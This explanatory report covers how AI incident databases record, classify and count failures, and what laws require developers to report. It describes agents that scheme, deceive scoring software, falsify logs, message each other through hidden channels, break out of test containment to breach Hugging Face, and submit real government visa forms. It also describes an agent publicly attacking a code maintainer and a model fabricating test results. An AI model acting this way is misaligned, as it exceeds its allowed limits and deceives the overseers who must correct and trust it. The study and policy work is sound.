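When the AIID held just over 750 incidents, its editors described their most difficult cases in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). They found that many events have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch case, it is uncertain when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and hard to say when the harm to a family ended. They also had to choose between one record for the scandal and a separate record for each family.

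Under the current guide, editors use the date of the event if they know it, otherwise the date of the first harm, and otherwise the publication date of the main source. This gives almost any record a date, but only one, so a chart of incidents by year would place the whole Dutch scandal in a single year.

Repeated events are also hard to divide into records. The AIID has one record for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and another for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A third record covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, because the sources did not describe the crashes separately. Chatbots make this harder because they have millions of users. Even a rare error can affect thousands of people, and no editor could write a record for each case. Variants were supposed to help, but an editor can't be sure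 that an event is a variant without knowing the system and the cause, and news reports often omit both.

Disinformation campaigns raise the same question of scale, since one operation may produce hundreds of fake videos. The AIID has records for whole Russian campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. The 2026 guide allows both kinds of record and lets one news article support both. Having both makes individual cases easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records will count some events twice.

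Some harms affect society without an identifiable victim. In one AIID record, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but say they are among the hardest to compare with others. Under the stricter 2026 guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the events behind it.

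Finally, the editors often could not learn how the system worked. Sometimes the developer had the information but had not published it. In other cases nobody had it, because adequate logs were never kept or had been destroyed. A law requiring companies to report incidents could help with unpublished information but could not replace missing logs. Paeth and colleagues recommend marking which technical causes are known and which are only likely.

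### Matching reports automatically

Editors have to check whether each new article describes an event already in the database, which takes longer as the database grows. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 snapshot of the AIID.

Their system converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts about the same thing get similar lists even if they use different words. It then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the new report. The researchers trained the system on three quarters of the data and tested it on 475 reports.

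| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| New system, titles only | 77.2% |
| New system, titles and full text | 98.2% |

The system would probably save an editor time, since it needs only a small model and nearly always ranks the right incident near the top. But the test was easier than the editor's real task. Every report belonged to an incident on the list, so the system never had to recognise a new event. Its training data probably also included other articles about many of the same incidents. When the researchers trained it on reports in chronological order, accuracy was mostly between 92% and 95%, with one dip to 88%. They have not yet tried it in the AIID's daily work.

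AIM's software also makes mistakes when deciding whether an event is new. With a ranked list, a person makes that decision, which seems better while duplicates are this common.

### What news coverage misses

Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps by which a harm reaches a database, and an event is left out if any step fails. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record of it. The record then has to reach someone who will publish it, the database has to pick up the publication, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

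The invented case of the customer who was given the wrong refund period but kept her coat would drop out at the first step, because she never discovers the error. The hypothetical credit score in the table would drop out a little later, because it harms many people slightly and none of them has the money to pursue a case. A fatal robotaxi crash in the United States passes every step, because the harm is obvious, a regulator investigates, and journalists write about it in English.

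The language of a news report greatly affects whether the AIID collects it. Most contributors submit articles that they happen to read, although some search for keywords or use translation software. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the editor Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then working backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. They also suggest that similar searches might find many more incidents in other countries whose news rarely appears in English.

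Failures inside companies enter these databases only if someone makes them public. The AIID has a record of an internal AI agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. OpenAI staff saw agents leaving one another messages in May 2026, but no news-based database could have recorded this until the company or a journalist disclosed it. Companies have legal reasons to keep such events private.

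Databases can also be slow to add incidents. In October 2022 a Kansas television station reported that a police lieutenant had used a licence-plate tracking system to monitor his estranged wife. The AIID added the case in September 2026, almost four years later. Researchers can still use such a record, but it comes too late to warn other police forces using the same system.

### Searching public posts for scheming

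Some people post evidence of AI failures online long before a journalist writes about them, if one ever does. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched such posts for signs of scheming. They define scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers do not share. They also included related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

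The researchers collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in the remaining posts, including text in screenshots, from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, combined those about the same event, and excluded experiments.

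| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

One of the 698 appears to be the OpenClaw email case. The post search covered it within weeks, while the AIID took at least two months to add it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, but the AIID's title mentions only a reported attempt to delete them.

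The highest-scoring incident, with 8 points, involved an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The case is unusually well documented because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no request for such behaviour.

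Most of the evidence is weaker. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score given when scheming is the likelier explanation but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is not fully credible. A screenshot can be fake, and a user may leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request. The researchers accept that ordinary errors could explain several of the most harmful cases, including a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service after a coding tool deleted and rebuilt part of a system.

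Some posts rely on the AI's own account of what it did wrong. In one, a model wrote that it had invented the results of a trading test "to sound authoritative". A model's account of its own motives is poor evidence. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw conclusions based on what Claude had written about its own break-ins.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined rating. A combined rating evens out each expert's quirks and is easier to match, so the higher score does not show that the model is more reliable than an expert. The researchers also chose the best of the nine models using the same 52 posts, which probably inflates its score.

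A sample of 52 is also far too small for estimating how many of the 698 incidents are false. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 500, the 183,420 posts would yield about 365 false reports, or some 40% of the 895 that passed. The real error rate may be lower or higher. To estimate it, someone would have to check a random sample of the accepted posts by hand, ideally by contacting the people who wrote them.

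Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had only a small fraction of the incidents they collected, and attributed this to its dependence on news. That is probably part of the reason, but many of the incidents would not have qualified anyway. An agent that falsely reports fixing a bug may only annoy its user, and the AIID excludes ordinary inconvenience. Their search of X also has gaps, since people who post about AI there are more likely to be programmers than patients or benefit claimants.

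The AIID's editors already accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it, so a search like this could give them leads, but two editors could not investigate them all. The project found about 140 incidents a month on one platform, almost three times as many as the AIID added each month between May and July 2026.

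## Classifying and counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) holds too many incidents for most people to read them all. If annotators apply labels consistently, the labels can help an engineer find the few incidents that concern her own system and help a legislator see which kinds of harm are becoming more common. The legislator also needs the database's counts to reflect what happens outside it, and they often don't.

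### Labels for cause and labels for harm

Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies into those that describe why an incident happened and those that describe the harm it did.

GMF, short for goals, methods and failures, describes the causes of incidents. The annotator records the system's purpose, such as translation, then the technology it used and the technical fault that led to the harm. The annotator also marks labels as "known" or "potential", because the evidence often doesn't settle the technical questions. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, the 2022 paper on GMF, explains that developers can use the linked labels to look up how earlier systems with the same purpose worked and why they failed. An engineer building a chatbot for delivery times could find the case of the coat this way if the list of faults includes outdated documents.

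The causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much coarser. It records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

The harm framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as a taxonomy of harm, but it only partly fits that description, since one of its domains, "malicious actors", is a cause of harm.

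The case of Air Canada's chatbot would probably receive these labels:

| Taxonomy | What the annotator records | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Purpose, technology, technical fault | Answering customers' questions; technology and fault unknown |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused the harm, intent, timing | AI system; unintentional; after release |
| CSET | Type of harm, and whether it is tangible | Tangible; financial loss |
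| MIT domain | Area of risk | Misinformation |

Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in using several taxonomies at once, because each describes a different aspect of an incident. They worry more about incompatible definitions, since a legal definition determines what a company must report. Incomplete labelling is a more practical problem. The AIID hosts all four taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none has been applied to every incident in the database, so a search by label misses unlabelled incidents.

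### How categories go out of date

A taxonomy of AI incidents becomes outdated as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An annotator using that list now would have to file most incidents under "other". Adding new categories solves this, but the old and new records are no longer comparable unless someone relabels the old ones.

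AI agents now pose the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a new archive of agent failures, compared the documented fields of older databases. It found that the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and MIT's tracker do not explicitly require a record of the mechanism by which an agent failed. Researchers therefore have to find agent incidents indirectly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined three kinds of search, one of which looked for "agent" and "bot" in titles. The searches returned 979 records from the AIID and AIAAIC. Removing duplicates left 950, and the study then excluded 255 that did not fit its criteria. A search like this can also miss an agent incident if the journalist called the agent an "assistant".

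Harm categories change too. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten categories from CSET and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Before these additions, an incident in which a chatbot worsened someone's delusions had no obvious category.

Even small changes in how incidents are grouped can create a false trend. In the AIID's round-up for February to April 2026, its editor Daniel Atherton counted seven incidents involving agents and other software workflows, and five involving cybersecurity. In the next round-up he combined the two groups and counted 11. The combined total had fallen from 12 to 11, but a reader who compared only the headings that mention agents would see a rise from seven to 11.

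### How well people and models agree on labels

MIT's AI Incident Tracker avoids incomplete labelling by having a language model classify every incident in the AIID. This also makes the categories easier to change, because the model can relabel the whole archive. However, it can't recover facts that the original news report left out. *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report* have used the tracker's results.

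MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how reliable such labels are. Two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten types of harm, assigned a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and labelled the cause, domain and subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on joint labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents using the same instructions.

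For labels without a natural order, such as domains, MIT counted how often two raters chose the same one. For severity and EU risk level, it also used quadratic weighted kappa. This measure corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of levels on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that one expert rated i and the other rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each level. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

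Suppose two experts rate four invented incidents on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Incident | Expert A | Expert B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the wrong refund period | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake video of a politician | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Delivery robot breaks a window | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Robotaxi injures a cyclist | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The term (k − 1)² cancels out, so the squared differences are enough. Their average is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average expected by chance comes from pairing each of A's four ratings with each of B's four. The squared differences of these 16 pairs add up to 30, for an average of 1.875. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.875, or about 0.73.

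With only four incidents, changing one rating can change kappa a lot. If B had rated the cyclist's injury 1 instead of 3, the experts would still agree exactly on two of the four incidents, but kappa would fall to −0.18.

In the pilot, agreement between the two experts was "fair" on harm severity (kappa 0.31) and "moderate" on EU risk level (kappa 0.56), according to a common scale for interpreting kappa. MIT suggests that incomplete news reports, the experts' different experience and the need for judgement all contributed to the disagreement. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, ten for each incident, but few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so many of the ratings were probably at the bottom of the severity scale, where agreement is easy and not very informative.

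Several models agreed with the joint labels on severity, cause and domain at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the experts' level of agreement did so by about one incident. The models did much worse on EU risk level, where four of the eight had a negative kappa.

MIT then revised the instructions for that task. It had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the models' explanations for their EU ratings, especially those for ratings that differed from the experts' labels, and propose five clarifications. It tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

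Clearer instructions probably helped. But the clarifications came from errors on these ten incidents, and MIT measured the improvement on the same ten, so the improvement may be smaller on other incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check this as it updates the tracker.

Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy. If a model matches the experts on eight of ten, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. An error that affects one incident in 20 would not appear in about 60% of ten-incident samples. Each incident received one subdomain, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains did not appear in the joint labels.

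A larger study would narrow these ranges, and newer models may do better. But the two experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.31, so a model that just matches that level of agreement will produce many severity labels that another careful reader would change. Better severity charts probably depend on clearer definitions of each level, so that experts agree more often.

### Why a count can rise

Even perfect labels would not make the number of entries a measure of danger. The expected number of entries in a database is:

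entries = use × failure rate × chance of coverage × chance of entry

Use is the number of times people use a system, and the failure rate is the share of those uses that cause harm. The chance of coverage is the share of failures that journalists or others publicize, and the chance of entry is the share of publicized failures that enter the database.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and one in a million causes harm. That makes 100 failures. If journalists cover 10% of them and editors add half of those, the database gains five entries. In each of the other rows, the count doubles without any increase in the failure rate.

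| What changes | Conversations | Failures per million | Failures | Covered | Added | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Use doubles | 200 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Journalists cover twice as many failures | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Editors add everything that journalists cover | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
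| Use quadruples and the failure rate halves | 400 million | 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals change as editors add older events, so the figure for 2025 will probably grow.

Counting incidents by date of entry gives a different number. Atherton's four quarterly round-ups list 466 new incident numbers from August 2025 to July 2026, and many of those events happened earlier. The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total up to then, and averaged 326 a month over six months.

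The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also counts hazards, and some of its entries are only warnings. For 12 September 2026, it lists two hazards that both appear to describe the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow AI development. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This share adjusts for the growing attention to AI, but not for how much people use it.

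Shares within a database can mislead in a similar way. MIT reports that the share of incidents due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. This does not necessarily mean that AI systems became more reliable. If capability failures went from 30 of 60 incidents to 90 of 360, their share would fall from a half to a quarter even though their number had tripled.

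### Fifteen entries from Kosovo

The AIID's entries from Kosovo show how the chance of an incident being recorded can change. Of the 15 Kosovo events added between May and July 2026, when Atherton was searching the local press, six had happened in 2025 but were missing from the database until then.

Atherton groups 14 of the 15 Kosovo entries under political and civic influence operations. That group had 25 entries in those three months, up from 16 in the previous three, but would have had only 11 without Kosovo. A chart would therefore show political manipulation rising by more than half or falling by almost a third, depending on whether one editor had spent time on Kosovo's newspapers. The earlier figure is also a poor baseline, because Atherton was already searching the news in neighbouring countries.

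Some of the increase may be real, since Kosovo held a snap election on 7 June 2026 and eight of the 15 events date from May. But at the same rate per person, the United States would have had more than 2,500 entries in those three months. Atherton's search probably explains most of that difference.

### Finding a denominator

To get an incident rate, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use that produced them. NASA's confidential aviation reports don't include the amount of use either, but aviation has good records of how many flights take off. AI companies seldom publish comparable figures.

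Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a denominator for conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the estimated number of Americans who use any chatbot. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

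| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times as many |

According to the estimate, each conversation had become less likely to produce a harmful response, but use had grown so much that more people received one. Someone who looked only at the database might conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous. A developer needs the rate of harmful responses to judge whether its safeguards work, while a health service needs the total to plan for patients.

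The estimate is fragile because it assumes a constant 60% rate of harmful responses from January 2024 to July 2025, so all of the improvement comes from the last five months, after OpenAI released new models. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots performed as ChatGPT did. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their figures, they found a 59% probability that the rate of harm had fallen while use rose, a 10% probability that both had risen, and a 32% probability that the trend was too unclear to classify.

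Self-driving cars are an easier case because companies have to report crashes to American regulators, and Waymo, which runs robotaxis, publishes its mileage. Waymo announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. Its cars had driven about as far in those seven months as in all the years before, so a doubling of total crashes would not have meant they were driving worse.

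Trends in deliberate misuse are much harder to measure, because criminals do not publish how many deepfakes they send, and few people report a scam that failed. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This problem affects a large part of the AIID, since MIT labels about half of the AIID's incidents as intentional.

A survey provides a different denominator, the number of people or organisations asked. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's annual count rose by 55%. But among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey did not include China, and its results also depend on what managers notice and are willing to admit.

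### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture estimates how many events two lists both missed, based on how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a later catch have marks.

Suppose a city's software wrongly rejects some claims for benefits. A legal charity lists 60 wrongful rejections among its clients, and a university finds 50 through a survey of claimants. Twenty cases are on both lists. The charity therefore found 20 of the university's 50 cases, or 40%. If it found 40% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 150:

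total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both = (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The two lists contain 90 different cases between them, so about 60 are missing from both.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Suppose both organisations take their cases from newspapers, which covered only 75 of the 150. The charity still lists 60 and the university 50. The charity's 60 are 80% of the covered cases, so on average it also lists 80% of the university's 50, an overlap of 40. The formula then gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75, which is the number of cases the newspapers covered, so the estimate omits the other 75.

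Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. If so, an estimate of the total number of incidents based on their overlap would be too low, because both databases would include the failures that interest journalists and miss the ones no journalist heard about.

Missed matches between records push the estimate the other way. If a researcher recognised only 20 of the 40 shared newspaper cases, because the two lists described them differently, the formula would return 150. That happens to be the right answer, but the researcher could not know that two errors had cancelled out.

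Both problems make real overlap figures hard to use. The study of agent incidents removed only 29 duplicates from its 979 records. If the records were evenly divided between the AIID and AIAAIC, the formula would give a total of about 8,300 incidents. That estimate is unreliable because the search terms may have found an incident in one archive and missed it in the other, and any duplicates the researchers failed to recognise would inflate the estimate further.

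Even aviation's large archives don't always allow researchers to estimate the number of unrecorded events from the overlap between lists. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many countries into 279,485 occurrences. More than one authority recorded 10,757 of them, but this overlap can't support an estimate of how many events every authority missed, because the corpus already includes the two global compilations that would have served as independent lists.

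Researchers have had more success with migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more elaborate version of the method on a United Nations database that names the sources for each event. It estimated that the database contained 53–72% of fatal incidents and 62–81% of deaths. The difference suggests that the database was more likely to include deadlier incidents, which violates the simple formula's assumption that all events are equally easy to find. The study also warns that if the database names only the first few sources for an event, the lists will seem to overlap less than they really do.

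An AI developer could try the method on its own systems, since an agent's action may leave traces in several logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for doing this, though it used only synthetic data. With three or more logs, statisticians can also correct for some of the dependence between the logs. To estimate how many actions had no chance of appearing in any log, they still have to make assumptions that they cannot test with the logs.

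## What AI developers must report to governments

Public databases depend on what journalists notice, so a law that makes developers report their own failures could reveal events that no newspaper covers. The European Union and California already have such laws, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. All of these laws set a high threshold for reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, by late November 2026, no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test had clearly met the American states' threshold.

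### What each law covers

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on benefits. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Both concern a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act as defining by its results. The event must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

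- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
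- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In California, deception by an AI model is the only kind of incident that developers may have to report before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act defines reportable incidents the same way, and Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied the reporting duty to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage.

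| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
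| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities, with a new office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents | Starts in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | Starts in 2027 |

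Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. But in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, few if any companies will have a system that Article 73 could apply to.

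Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, as originally scheduled, but they generally have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office spent the first year mostly advising companies and could not use its formal powers of investigation until August 2026.

Many failures in public databases fall outside all of these laws. Air Canada would not have had to report its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares, because a lost refund is not serious harm to property and the chatbot was not a high-risk system. Article 73 should cover cases like the Dutch benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to violations of families' rights.

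None of the five duties requires a developer to publish its report. California exempts the reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that combines the information and removes the names.

The deadlines also give a company more time if it is slow to notice a failure. California's deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected its model's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September and told the police in early October. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic could have met California's 15-day deadline even though more than two months had passed since the model sent it, but it would probably have missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

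It also helps to name who should receive reports. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI learned one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then wrote to a general enquiries email address. OpenAI later apologised, saying that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

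### What American federal agencies ask for

At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta found no federal law in the United States that clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard", "misuse" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the bill's sponsors introduced it in June 2026.

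In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer described that assignment in early November but did not mention a finished process. Until one exists, a company that wants to comply has to work out for itself what to send and to whom.

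The most specific federal text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in mid-October. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI. Its ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

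The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. They define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on how far the agent may act without oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it happens during training and affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

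These definitions depend on what the agent did, whereas the EU and California look mostly at the harm that followed. In the visa application case, for example, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form, which happened repeatedly between May and August. Nobody was harmed, so a report under the EU or California definition would be hard to justify. Hoefer considers it a clear example of what the federal agencies call a control incident.

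An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions is different, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies do not treat such an attack as the primary cause of a control incident, so a developer may have to read the agent's logs to find out what prompted its action before classifying the event. The clothing shop's chatbot would not qualify as a control incident either, because it kept to its task and repeated what was in its help file.

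After an incident, the agencies want developers to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write an after-action report, which is much like a post-mortem. Several of the practices correspond closely to what went wrong at OpenAI before and during the Hugging Face breach:

| Practice | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | Agents used a service for software packages as a message board |
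| Keep logs that are hard to tamper with | About 7% of the transcripts that outside researchers received contained false entries made by agents |
| Create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents | Days passed between Hugging Face's public announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible |
| Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its tests, and agents reached the internet by another route the next day |

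A developer that had followed this advice in June would have had a better chance of preventing the breach, though the agencies wrote it three months later and probably had the case in mind. The advice also leaves important decisions to each company, including the criteria for scoring an incident's severity. The agencies list severity scores among the subjects that need further work. Two companies could therefore score the same event differently, and one might report it while the other did not.

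### The Hugging Face breach under the laws

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these laws. Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September by the research organisation GovAI.

The wording of SB 53 makes that conclusion understandable. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The provision on deception comes closest to applying. Many of the agents were trying to deceive the software that scored them, and the test measured their skill at hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. But a prosecutor would also have to show that their deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which is difficult when a model has tricked a scoring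 program, even if the same habit could be dangerous elsewhere.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach, because there was no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

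OpenAI seems to have considered the Hugging Face incident serious enough to report, but not one in which its agents also targeted the code library RubyGems. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of attempted hacking. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

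Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third event. In May, thousands of its agents reportedly took over a German website and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report this. But *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a Brussels Times article about the website, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential.

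The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

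A formal request is more demanding than a conversation because a company risks a fine if it ignores the request or gives incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. It can send such a request to any developer of general-purpose models, so the investigation does not depend on whether the breach was a serious incident.

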